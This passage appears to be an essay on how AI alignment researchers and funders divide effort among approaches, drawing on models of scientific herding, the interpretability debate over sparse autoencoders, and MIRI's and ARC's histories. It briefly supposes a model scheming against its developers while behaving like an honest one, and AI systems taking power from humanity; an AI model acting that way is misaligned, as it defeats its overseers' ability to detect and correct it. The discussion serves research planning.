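Credit is probably a weak incentive for the institute's researchers. They work on an unusual approach, so few people can judge their results, and a solution that arrives after the deadline may bring them no credit. Their leaders and donors will have to decide how many people stay, rather than rely on researchers' ambition to spread them out.

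### How a field can settle too early

Researchers who begin on different approaches may still abandon one of them too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model in which scientists choose between two methods, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then revises their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

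Zollman checked whether everyone in each simulated group had settled on the better method after 10,000 rounds. Groups in which all the scientists saw all the results did worst, and groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours did best. When everyone sees every result, a few unlucky ones can turn the whole group against the better method. Nobody then uses it or produces the results that would correct the mistake.

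In a real example from medicine, a 1954 study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living there. Most researchers concluded that bacteria could not cause stomach ulcers and worked on acid instead, but the study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A handful of doctors kept treating ulcers with antibiotics, apparently with success, but few people took notice. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

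Zollman found that stubbornness can protect a field in the same way as poor communication. If scientists start with strong opinions, they keep testing their favourite method despite some bad results, and it is then best for everyone to see all the results. But if stubborn scientists also hear little from each other, they may never agree. Stubbornness and poor communication both slow a field, which is a serious problem in alignment. The institute has about four years left for research, so it doesn't have time for thirty years of disagreement, but it does have time for a few people to keep testing an approach after its first bad result.

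### What researchers would need to know

Kitcher and Strevens assume in their models that every scientist knows how many people work on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens without that knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance. With a range of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone, and the scientists divided themselves well between the projects. At 12 units or less, most worked on the easier project, a severe misallocation, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one.

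In a second test, the scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how easy the projects were. Their guesses were right on average, but 1% to 7% of the scientists still ended up on the wrong project, and up to 12% did when the two projects differed more in difficulty.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a probability such as 0.6 describes anything real. An approach rests on either good assumptions or bad ones. Chemists who believed in phlogiston never had any chance of understanding chemical reactions, whatever odds they would have given. Such probabilities are best understood as bets, which informed people will place differently.

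This is a good objection to the claim that ambition will divide a field correctly without anyone planning it, but a weaker one to dividing the field on purpose, which Muldoon and Weisberg themselves think is often right. Suppose a funder assigns seven teams to the better approach and three to the second because it believes the second has a limit of 0.2, but the limit is actually 0.05. The chance of a solution is then 59.8%, still slightly higher than the 59.6% from putting all ten teams on the better approach. The mistake matters little because the last three teams would have added so little to the better approach.

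### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers faced this question after Google DeepMind's team changed course. The team first cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had performed poorly in its tests. By December 2025 it had also given up the larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team gives several reasons for thinking this aim is still far out of reach. One is that networks partly repair themselves. When researchers switch off one component to see what it does, others may take over its work, which makes the result misleading. Another is that modern models use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, so researchers have much more to explain than a single calculation.

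Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing personally, defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares judging a model by its behaviour to finding a software bug by making the program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer can easily form a false picture. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program and can expose several false assumptions at once. Seeing inside a model would matter most if it were scheming against its developers, because it might behave just as an honest model would.

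Gao's second argument is about AI systems that don't exist yet. Developers who know only that a safety method has worked so far can't tell when it will stop working. If they know why it works, they can better judge whether it will work on a very different system, and may notice that it is about to fail.

Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. In one possible test, researchers use a written explanation of when a feature is active to predict its activity, replace the real values in the model with the predictions, and check whether the model performs as well as before. In another, they disable everything outside a circuit, a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the circuit was enough to produce it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao's colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker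 tests and try to move on to stricter ones.

There has been progress by the weaker measures. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, that is more than 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out a whole class of other components. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and often needs only a day to understand the result. But the comparison is biased towards the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the team trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 work explained an existing model. Gao's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

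In the first comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that full understanding is unattainable. If it means one person can answer any question about a model, that person would need to hold more detail than anyone can. If it means a person can answer any one question given enough time, they must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong, which also requires all the detail. Defenders of the goal could settle for good arguments instead of certainty. Shah used to be more hopeful about that, but now thinks self-repair makes it hard in practice. Shah also sees little reason to call research with this lower standard ambitious rather than pragmatic.

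Shah nevertheless likes most of the ambitious projects and wants the field to continue them, partly because they may apply to future systems that differ greatly from today's. Gao, who argues the opposite side, admits that full understanding might be impossible. They disagree about the goal much more than about whether anyone should do the work. Shah's argument is strong against promising to certify that a model hides nothing, but it does not rule out a partial explanation that reveals why a model misbehaved.

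Another commenter gave a reason to want more than practical tools. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide which models to keep, they will tend to keep models whose faults the signal misses, so the signal becomes less informative as they rely on it more. People who understood the fault could correct its cause, so the commenter expects ambitious research to be more useful in the end, if it arrives in time. The commenter also thinks research should count as promising if ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, could produce useful results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five.

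Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to this whole style of reasoning because he thinks people who choose projects by expected impact, comparative advantage and a ten-year limit will steer away from fundamental science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo saw the same attitude in much of AI safety and wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on solving the problem. He later clarified that he considered Google DeepMind's approach more principled than most of his other examples.

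One reply to Ngo was that many people believe modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. Ngo's examples also suffer from survivorship bias. Still, his objection exposes a gap in comparisons like the institute's. Its leaders can estimate the value of a solution because they know roughly what it would do, but they have no comparable way to value a discovery that nobody has imagined, and may leave it out.

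Google DeepMind answers that its claim concerns the marginal researcher, the next person who has to choose. It does not want ambitious work to stop, and it agrees that some of the field should follow pure curiosity. But it expects too many people to do so, because researchers enjoy that kind of work.

If two of the ten teams are on the better approach, moving a third there raises the chance of a solution from 50.1% to 57.0%. If nine are already there, moving the tenth lowers the chance from 62.5% to 59.6%. So Google DeepMind's advice could have been right for the average interpretability researcher in 2025 and become wrong once enough people had followed it. Google DeepMind also admits that it finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Muldoon and Weisberg described this problem, and counting who works on what each year could reduce it.

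The two sides also disagree about how to judge the people who remain. Google DeepMind wants ambitious work to be judged on practical tasks, as other methods are. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that researchers can't combine this standard with a standard of understanding and should commit to one. A funder could avoid this conflict by dividing the money first, then judging the ambitious share by tests like Gao's for several years before asking for a practical benefit. If all projects have to compete under the same standard every year, the minority approach will probably disappear, even if everyone agrees that the field should keep it.

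### The neuron findings of late 2026

Interest in SAEs grew partly from a belief that individual neurons, a network's basic units, are hard to interpret because each one mixes unrelated concepts. Two findings weaken that belief. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if researchers count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. Anthropic's claim is weaker, since a neuron could still do different jobs at different times.

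This is good news for people who stayed with ambitious interpretability. An SAE only approximates a network's activity, and Google DeepMind saw no sign that the error would go away. Neurons are the network's own parts, so researchers who work with them directly avoid that error. The story also resembles the ulcer research, because a widely shared belief may have turned people away from the simplest method.

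If neurons are mostly readable, there is less need for SAEs to replace them with something else. That makes the decision to cut back SAE research look better.

Researchers also need more than readable neurons to understand a network. If nine in ten neurons are readable, meaning that they have one main function, a circuit of six neurons chosen at random has a 53% chance of containing only readable ones. For a circuit of fifty, the chance is 0.5%. Researchers would also have to explain how the neurons work together, which remains difficult even in tiny networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers) that still lacked a full explanation.

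The findings therefore justify moving some people back, but probably not many. In the example with ten teams, raising the second approach's limit from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the best division from seven and three to six and four. Only one team moves despite the large improvement in the second approach's prospects, because three were already exploring it.

### How MIRI and ARC divided their work

An organisation can divide its staff among approaches, as a field can. When MIRI dropped its 2017 research push as its main effort, some of its researchers left, some tried to rescue the work and others started different experiments. According to MIRI, those who left were particularly suited to the research it was moving away from.

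This arrangement let people who still believed in the theory test their belief while the leaders looked for other approaches. But MIRI did not say how many people were in each of the three groups, or what date or result would end the rescue attempt. Without such a limit, a rescue team can end up continuing the old agenda with fewer people.

MIRI was also considering whether to host several approaches whose researchers would exchange ideas. It already had some variety. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming in advance where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Both belong to agent foundations, and neither depended on the failed project.

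MIRI eventually chose policy and communications instead, and in 2024 its agent foundations team left to continue independently. The field survived, but as the work of scattered individuals and small groups. Funding for theory has grown since then. Resolution's grant of up to $160 million is more than twenty times what MIRI spent in 2020, but Resolution covers a much wider range of theory. A donor who wants to preserve agent foundations can't assume that general funding for alignment theory will reach it.

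ARC had a theory programme and a team that tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. In 2023 the testing team became a separate nonprofit, now called METR, and ARC kept the theory programme. The two kinds of work need different people and run at different speeds. A testing team has to respond whenever a company releases a model, and if it shares managers and a budget with a few theorists, urgent testing can easily crowd out the slower theoretical work. Separating also lets each group raise money from donors interested in its work.

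The theorists at ARC have since adopted a more measurable goal. They want to estimate a network's average output from its internal structure, at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. Anyone can compare the two estimates, so this goal is more like LIGO's sensitivity than MIRI's scores from 1 to 5. AlgZoo gives them small networks to practise on, and shows how far the theory is from applying to a model like Claude or Gemini.

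The hypothetical institute could copy either arrangement. If its theorists and test builders would help each other, they should stay together, as MIRI's did in 2020. If donors would keep asking the theorists to help with the tests, the leaders should separate the two groups, or at least their budgets.

### When a team is too small

How many of the institute's twelve researchers should stay depends on how much a small team can achieve. With five years left, staying is worth 11.8 points if all twelve do it, and building tests is worth 5.6. Suppose the value of the tests is proportional to the number of people who build them. The value of the theory could depend on team size in two ways.

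The first is the curve used for the ten teams, where the first few people achieve most of what a large team would. The second is another curve from Kitcher, for work that needs a critical mass. If twelve people are enough to realise the approach's full chance, then n people realise this share of it:

3(n/12)² − 2(n/12)³

Six people would have half the chance that twelve have, but two would have only 7% of it. The table adds the value of the theory to the value of the tests:

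| Researchers who stay with the theory | Total value if the first few achieve most | Total value if the theory needs a critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 9 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If a small team can do most of the work, five researchers should stay and seven should build tests. This split beats both options the leaders compared earlier, when they assumed everyone would do the same thing. If the theory needs a critical mass, the leaders should keep nearly everyone on it, and keeping two people is slightly worse than keeping none.

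The best choice also changes if the institute's approach fails the test described earlier. Keeping all twelve people on the theory is then worth only 3.9 points. If small teams are productive, three people should still continue, which gives a total of 7.2 points. If the theory needs a critical mass, leaving three people on it gives 4.8 points, and the institute would do better to move everyone to the tests.

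Its leaders can look for evidence of which curve applies. If the best results came from two or three people at a whiteboard, a small team may be enough. MIRI's first research workshop produced a result with only four participants. By contrast, four physicists could not have built and run LIGO's detectors. AI tools may also reduce the number of people an approach needs, particularly if most of the staff were needed to check proofs or write software.

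Some approaches need a critical mass of teams. If an approach produces almost nothing with fewer than four teams, no single team has a reason to start on it, however good it might be. Kitcher pointed out that the head of a large laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A large group can also do damage by leaving, because too few teams may remain to make progress. Before a large team changes course, its leaders should therefore ask the remaining groups whether they could continue without it.

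A team that is too small to make progress may still be worth keeping for what it knows. The institute loses about 0.9 points by keeping two of the twelve away from the tests. If there is an even chance that it will want to return to the theory, the pair must save it 1.9 points on its return to be worth keeping. That is about what the institute would lose by starting a year late, if the theory then looked as promising as it did before the test. If the chance of a return is only 20%, the pair must save 4.7 points, equivalent to more than two years of rebuilding. The pair would not be worth keeping in either case if a newcomer could learn the theory from good notes in six months.

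The few who stay must also be able to preserve what the group has learned. A researcher working alone has nobody to check a proof or notice a mistake, and the approach is lost if that person takes another job. Two or three researchers can teach a newcomer and explain why earlier attempts failed, which papers often leave out. They need enough contact with the rest of the field to notice when a new tool or result removes the obstacle. They also accept a greater risk of finding nothing and receiving no credit, so a one-year contract is a poor offer. The leaders could promise them three years of pay and agree at the start which developments would bring the other researchers back.

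## Telling the field that an approach looks unpromising

Once the invented institute's leaders have moved some of their staff to other work, outsiders will want to know why, including any researchers considering the same agenda and any donors funding something similar. The leaders' answer is evidence about the approach from people who have spent seven years on it. It will also affect how many others keep working on the approach, and therefore how likely anyone is to succeed.

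### Three different claims

A disappointed team may claim that it failed, that its approach doesn't work, or that nobody will solve the problem in time. People often move from one of these claims to another, but each needs different evidence.

To support the claim "we failed", a team needs only an honest record of what it tried and what happened. The approach may still be sound, since the team may have carried it out badly.

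An organisation that says an approach fails is claiming that it would fail for any team that tried it, including better ones. Good evidence for this would be several competent teams getting stuck at the same point, a failure on an easy version of the problem, or a proof that the approach cannot work.

The claim that nobody will solve the problem in time also covers approaches the team has never tried, and it depends on a forecast of the deadline. Suppose ten independent approaches each have a 5% chance of solving a problem in time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If a team proves that its own approach cannot work, that chance falls only to 37%. To conclude that nobody will solve the problem in time, the team would have to know a great deal about the other nine approaches, or show that all ten rest on the same mistake.

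The broader the claim, the more harm it does if it is wrong. In the earlier example, seven teams work on one approach and three on a less promising one, which gives a 64.7% chance of a solution. If two of the three teams on the less promising approach leave the field because of a mistaken verdict on that approach, the chance falls to 61.5%. If five of the ten teams leave because of a mistaken verdict on the whole problem, and the rest divide themselves between the two approaches as well as they can, it falls to 55.7%. If the verdict is right, the teams that leave can do something more useful.

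### How a field can abandon a good approach

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained herding, in which sensible people can all make the same mistake by watching each other.

Suppose an approach is equally likely to be good or bad. Each team studies it privately and gets a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is right two times in three. The teams then decide one after another whether to work on it. They can see what earlier teams decided, but not what those teams found. The first two teams get unfavourable signals and leave. The third gets a favourable signal, which doubles the odds that the approach is good, but each earlier departure halves them:

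odds that the approach is good = 1 × 2 × ½ × ½ = ½

Odds of one to two mean a chance of one in three, so the third team leaves as well, despite its own favourable evidence. Every later team would reason the same way. From the third team onwards, the departures add no new information about the approach, even though they look like a growing consensus.

If teams follow their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced, the field will abandon one good approach in five, however many teams there are. If 25 teams instead published their signals and went with the majority, they would abandon only about 4% of good approaches.

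The third team also assumed that the second had judged the approach independently. If the second team only copied the first, the third has counted the same evidence twice. The correct odds are 1 × 2 × ½ = 1, so the third team has left an approach that was as likely to be good as bad. If it thinks there is an even chance that the second team copied, it should put the chance that the approach is good at 44%.

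If a team reports only that an approach looks unpromising, readers can't tell whether it reached that verdict independently or copied it from another team. If a second team publishes its reasons, a third can see whether the second ran its own experiment and whether the fault it found affects other versions of the approach.

If researchers abandon an approach without telling anyone, the field will be too hopeful about it because nobody has recorded the failures, and newcomers will repeat work that has already failed.

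### MIRI's unpublished research

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason was the risk that MIRI's ideas would help others build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two older discoveries. Interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number in a calculation, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so it would be safe to publish something like it. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

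Researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous and thought more freely at closed retreats where nobody expected to share anything. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from them.

Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would get less criticism from outside. Researchers elsewhere would miss ideas they could have used, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. He still thought the policy would speed up the research.

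That list leaves out a problem that appeared only when the research failed. When MIRI announced in December 2020 that its search for new foundations for AI had largely failed, it gave few technical details. Someone with a similar idea therefore could not find out whether MIRI had already tried it.

Suppose there are five ways to build such foundations, and MIRI has shown that one of them doesn't work. A new team of twelve picks one of the five at random and needs three years to test it. The team has a 20% chance of repeating MIRI's work, so it wastes 7.2 researcher-years on average. The same is true of every other new team of that size that picks at random.

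An idea can fail as a basis for alignment and still help someone build more powerful AI, so MIRI had a reason to leave out some details. But it could probably have described where the work got stuck without publishing the most promising parts. Soares could not tell why the project had failed, and outsiders might have used that description to help work it out.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. People should therefore try to raise the logarithm of the odds of survival:

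log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds. This gives people with very little hope a reason to keep making small improvements. Yudkowsky called such improvements "dignity".

Because of the date, readers could not tell how much of the essay was a joke. A MIRI staff member explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title and the final answer were jokes but the pessimism was real. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to adopt Yudkowsky's way of thinking.

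The essay distressed some readers. One had cried over it and asked how to cope. Another complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly all other approaches without making clear what people should do instead, which left some of them feeling "hung out to dry". The staff member replied with several suggestions, including looking for new approaches to alignment and building teams that could take advantage of an unexpected breakthrough. This advice was useful, but it was in the comments, where many people who saw the title would never find it.

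The staff member also argued that a pessimistic forecast should not have to meet a higher standard than an optimistic one. That is fair, since both are claims about the same probability. The critic replied that the problem was the missing explanation, because Yudkowsky seemed to have become more pessimistic and readers could not tell what had changed.

*Don't die with dignity* accepted the forecast for the sake of argument but disliked the mood. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, losing players work out which cards could still save them, called their outs, and plan for one of them to turn up. In alignment, this means searching for plans that could succeed and working on them, without pretending that success is likely. The writer saw this as Yudkowsky's own strategy in a more motivating form. The writer had also spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from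 hearing that every plan would fail, but this is one second-hand report, and the writer did not know how common the effect was.

Several commenters pointed out that card players know what is in the deck, while researchers don't know which plans could work or how many they have overlooked. People who believe they have found the only remaining out may use it to justify something reckless. The writer also admitted to knowing no outs at present, only some things an out might require. The advice is therefore most useful to someone who has just heard that one approach fails, because it encourages them to look for another, but someone who has heard that every approach will fail needs a reason to believe an out exists.

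### Christiano's disagreements

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which has more than forty numbered points. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

Christiano agreed that there was a good chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties, and that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of revision.

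Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, among other things, about how much MIRI's failures prove. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is hard came largely from personal experience of working on it. But society had spent very little effort on the problem, Christiano argued, and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, but Christiano did not think this was much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

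Christiano also objected to how Yudkowsky dismissed whole lines of research. Finding a flaw in one plan for using interpretability during training doesn't show that every such plan will fail, because future researchers can choose different details. A critic has to consider the strongest existing plan and ask whether the flaw is likely to remain as people learn more.

These are good arguments against inferring "nobody can succeed" from "we failed". They don't show that alignment is easy, and Christiano accepted that it may be very hard. Yudkowsky might still be right for reasons unrelated to MIRI's record. Christiano suggested testing those reasons with predictions, and recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. One lost bet about physics is weak evidence about his views on AI, but outsiders could judge better from a public series of predictions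 than from either person's confidence.

One commenter had privately written a similar list of objections when *AGI Ruin* came out, including that Yudkowsky confused "alignment is hard" with "alignment is impossible within our time limit". Yudkowsky replied "Why privately?!" and asked whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano had done so. In the herding model, a field goes wrong when people keep evidence to themselves, because others cannot use it. Another commenter said Yudkowsky's own writing had taught many readers to keep quiet even if they believed they had a solution.

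Publishing the reasons helped in one way. A reader who had expected the list to be gloomy found no new kind of obstacle in it and came away thinking alignment was easier than they had believed. A bare announcement that everyone was doomed could not have had that effect.

### Was the rest of the field as pessimistic?

Surveys from around that time suggest that it was not. In 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reported answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people surveyed, all of whom worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents were asked how likely it was that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity or its potential, by not doing what the people deploying them intended. The five MIRI researchers who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, an average of 80%.

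In another survey, the 75 of 135 researchers who replied gave any kind of existential catastrophe from AI an average probability of 23% and a median of 10%. The two surveys used different definitions, and five people are a small sample, but the gap is too wide to ignore. A newcomer who knew the field only through MIRI's essays would have greatly overestimated how pessimistic it was.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026. They also measured fear of a catastrophe rather than doubt about a research approach. For example, someone may expect alignment research to fail but think that governments will stop dangerous AI in time. Detecting herding would require asking respondents about each approach separately, and asking how much of their opinion came from their own work.

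### The discussion of MIRI's 2024 update

In January 2024 MIRI wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. One commenter replied that MIRI's "giving up" had severely demoralised many young people who might have worked on a solution. Another had also found it demoralising, but thought MIRI was right to speak up if it believed the solutions were out of reach. In this commenter's view, people should do what they think works and not trick others into trying something they themselves no longer believe in.

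It is better for an organisation to be honest when an approach looks unpromising, partly because newcomers have more to lose than the organisation does. Someone choosing a career needs to know if the most experienced people in the field expect to fail. They also need to know why, because a person with a different background may not face the same obstacle.

A second worry was that MIRI could lose credibility. If it spent the next few years telling everyone that alignment is hard, and researchers then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress wasn't real, since most people cannot tell. Another commenter answered that MIRI should "call it as they see it", and that if it turned out to be wrong, people ought to trust it less on other subjects and give more weight to organisations that had been right. Someone speaking from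 MIRI's side had drafted almost the same reply.

That answer covers real progress but not illusory progress, which would unfairly reduce trust in MIRI. MIRI could protect itself by describing in advance one result that would make it more hopeful and one that would not. When a company later announced a breakthrough, outsiders could compare it with those descriptions.

MIRI's side also pointed out that policymakers can check some claims more easily than others. They can find out that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. They would find it much harder to establish that a solution is generations away. A commenter who had argued with MIRI since 2011 thought the weaker claims were enough. This person put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50% and thought that more than justified a pause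 in AI development. The MIRI speaker disagreed, and would have been much less keen on government intervention if they hadn't believed that alignment would come too late.

The same commenter thought that MIRI had once been too confident of solving alignment quickly and was now too confident that it was hard. Yet a reader of MIRI's update on the EA Forum praised its "impressive epistemic humility". They can both be right, because MIRI was humble in admitting that its own research had not succeeded but very confident in predicting that everyone else would fail too.

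### DeepMind's negative results

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of course in December 2025, Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Neel Nanda for writing about it and added, "Most people pivot quietly." This is hard to check because quiet pivots leave few records, but it is plausible, since a researcher who announces a failure risks embarrassment while most of the benefit goes to other people.

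Hendrycks also blamed the field's "genius worship" for interpretability's years of dominance. If he is right, herding can draw people into an approach as well as out of it. In their March 2025 report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculated that something similar had happened on a smaller scale, with the interpretability community investing too much in SAEs.

Because they published their experiments as well as their decision, other researchers could see how widely the conclusion applied. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues drew on the field's negative results to argue that SAEs may be poor at acting on concepts researchers already know about, such as harmful intent, but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Google DeepMind came to a similar view. A researcher who had heard only that SAEs don't work might have given up on both uses.

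Publication also lets readers check whether several verdicts are independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at jobs such as spotting poor-quality data. This supports the DeepMind team's conclusion, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies. In the earlier example, three independent failures lowered the chance that SAEs are good from 50% to 20%. If two of the three had shared all their assumptions, they would count as one failure, and the chance would be 28%. For two studies that share some researchers, as these do, the figure would lie between 20% and 28%, because the same people can run different experiments and still be surprised by the results.

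A separate group later found a more basic fault. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data they had built, whose true features they therefore knew. The true features of a real language model can't be known in this way. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. This is better evidence that the approach fails than another disappointing application would be, because the results could be checked against a known right answer. But it doesn't rule out the fourth design, and artificial data may differ from the activity of a real model.

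Even a carefully limited statement can become broader when other people repeat it. In May 2025, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had announced it was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. DeepMind's team had deprioritised only its fundamental research on SAEs, and planned to explore other parts of the field. Anyone relying on the article would have thought a leading team had abandoned the whole subject. The team did give up its larger aim of reverse-engineering networks seven months later, but that was a separate decision, made for additional reasons.

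### A donor's questions

Donors need much the same information as researchers. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, one reader asked for a list of the organisation's outputs and budgets over the past several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still give the hours spent on them, their general type and whether they were still running.

A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason no such list existed. MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. The employee said donors who wanted to buy a known product should "rightly send fewer of their dollars" to MIRI.

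The reader was not satisfied, since other organisations also run unusual projects and still account for them. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what the record suggested about future projects.

Answering in a personal capacity, the employee considered the work on agent foundations a clear success, because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also considered the book a clear success and thought the failed research push had been the right bet. The employee said that projects did better when led by someone with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, well-defined projects succeeded more often than large or vague ones. The employee could not say how this record would help an outsider judge new projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done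 before.

These answers were candid, and it is reasonable for an organisation to look for donors who accept a high risk of failure. But such donors particularly need the record, because they can learn almost nothing from one failure about whether a risky bet was sensible. If MIRI had given each of ten projects a 10% chance of success, ten failures would be unremarkable, since that would happen 35% of the time. If it had given each a 30% chance, that would happen only 3% of the time, and donors would have good reason to doubt its judgement. They could check this from a short table of each project's cost, original odds and outcome, which would not reveal any technical secrets.

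### What a useful statement contains

Researchers deciding whether to stay with an approach need to know what the organisation tried, what failed, how sure it is, what nobody has tried yet, what would change its mind, and whether it advises others to leave. Three of the statements compare as follows:

| | MIRI, 2020 | MIRI, 2024 | Smith and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was tried | A one-sentence outline | A short history of its own work | Methods, data and models in detail |
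| What failed | The main project, for unknown reasons | Progress across the field, which was too slow | SAE probes, mainly on unfamiliar prompts |
| How sure | Too little hope to keep it as the main effort | "Very unlikely" that the field succeeds in time | Pessimistic about SAEs as a game-changer, unsure which flaws can be fixed |
| What remains untried | Possible new strategies, but no details of the failed theory | Making people more intelligent first | Several specific projects on SAEs' known flaws |
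| What would change their minds | Not given | Not given | An important and tractable direction, or major progress on the flaws |
| Advice to others | None | Mixed | Put less into SAEs, but don't all leave |

MIRI's 2020 statement is a good example of saying "we failed". Soares admitted the failure plainly and did not claim to know that the theory was wrong. But other researchers could do almost nothing with the statement, because they did not know what MIRI had built or where it had got stuck. In the same statement, MIRI repeated its pessimism about most other groups' proposals without giving reasons.

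The 2024 update makes the broadest claim, that the field will not solve alignment in time. MIRI supported its view of the deadline with a poll of its researchers, but its criticism of other groups' work rested mainly on its own judgement that most of them were avoiding the core difficulties. It linked to longer arguments elsewhere.

The advice in MIRI's update was hard to interpret. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Yet MIRI also planned to continue some alignment research, and often encouraged researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A young researcher could have read the update as advice to leave the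 field, to join a different group or to carry on. MIRI's staff disagreed, so giving each leader's advice separately would have been clearer.

The DeepMind report is the most useful of the three, partly because it concerned one tool and a measurable task, and the team had no need to keep its methods secret. The team suggested that people who continued with SAEs should spend less time on small improvements in accuracy and more on understanding particular flaws, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to cases that a narrower feature already covers. The team was encouraged that a modified design, the Matryoshka SAE, had recently made progress on this flaw.

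Even this report could have been more precise about what would make the team reconsider. People can disagree about what counts as "significant progress". The team could have promised to reconsider if a new SAE design cut the linear probe's loss on unfamiliar prompts from 0.048 to below 0.01, which anyone could have checked.

The invented institute could meet all six requirements in a few lines if it failed its test on the simplified problem. It would publish the method and the point where it broke down, and report that its estimate of the chance that the approach is sound had fallen from 33% to 11%. It would list the untried variations and promise to reconsider the approach if any team solved the simplified problem. It might advise groups with the same assumptions to move most of their people to other work, but advise any group that could do without the failed assumption to carry on.
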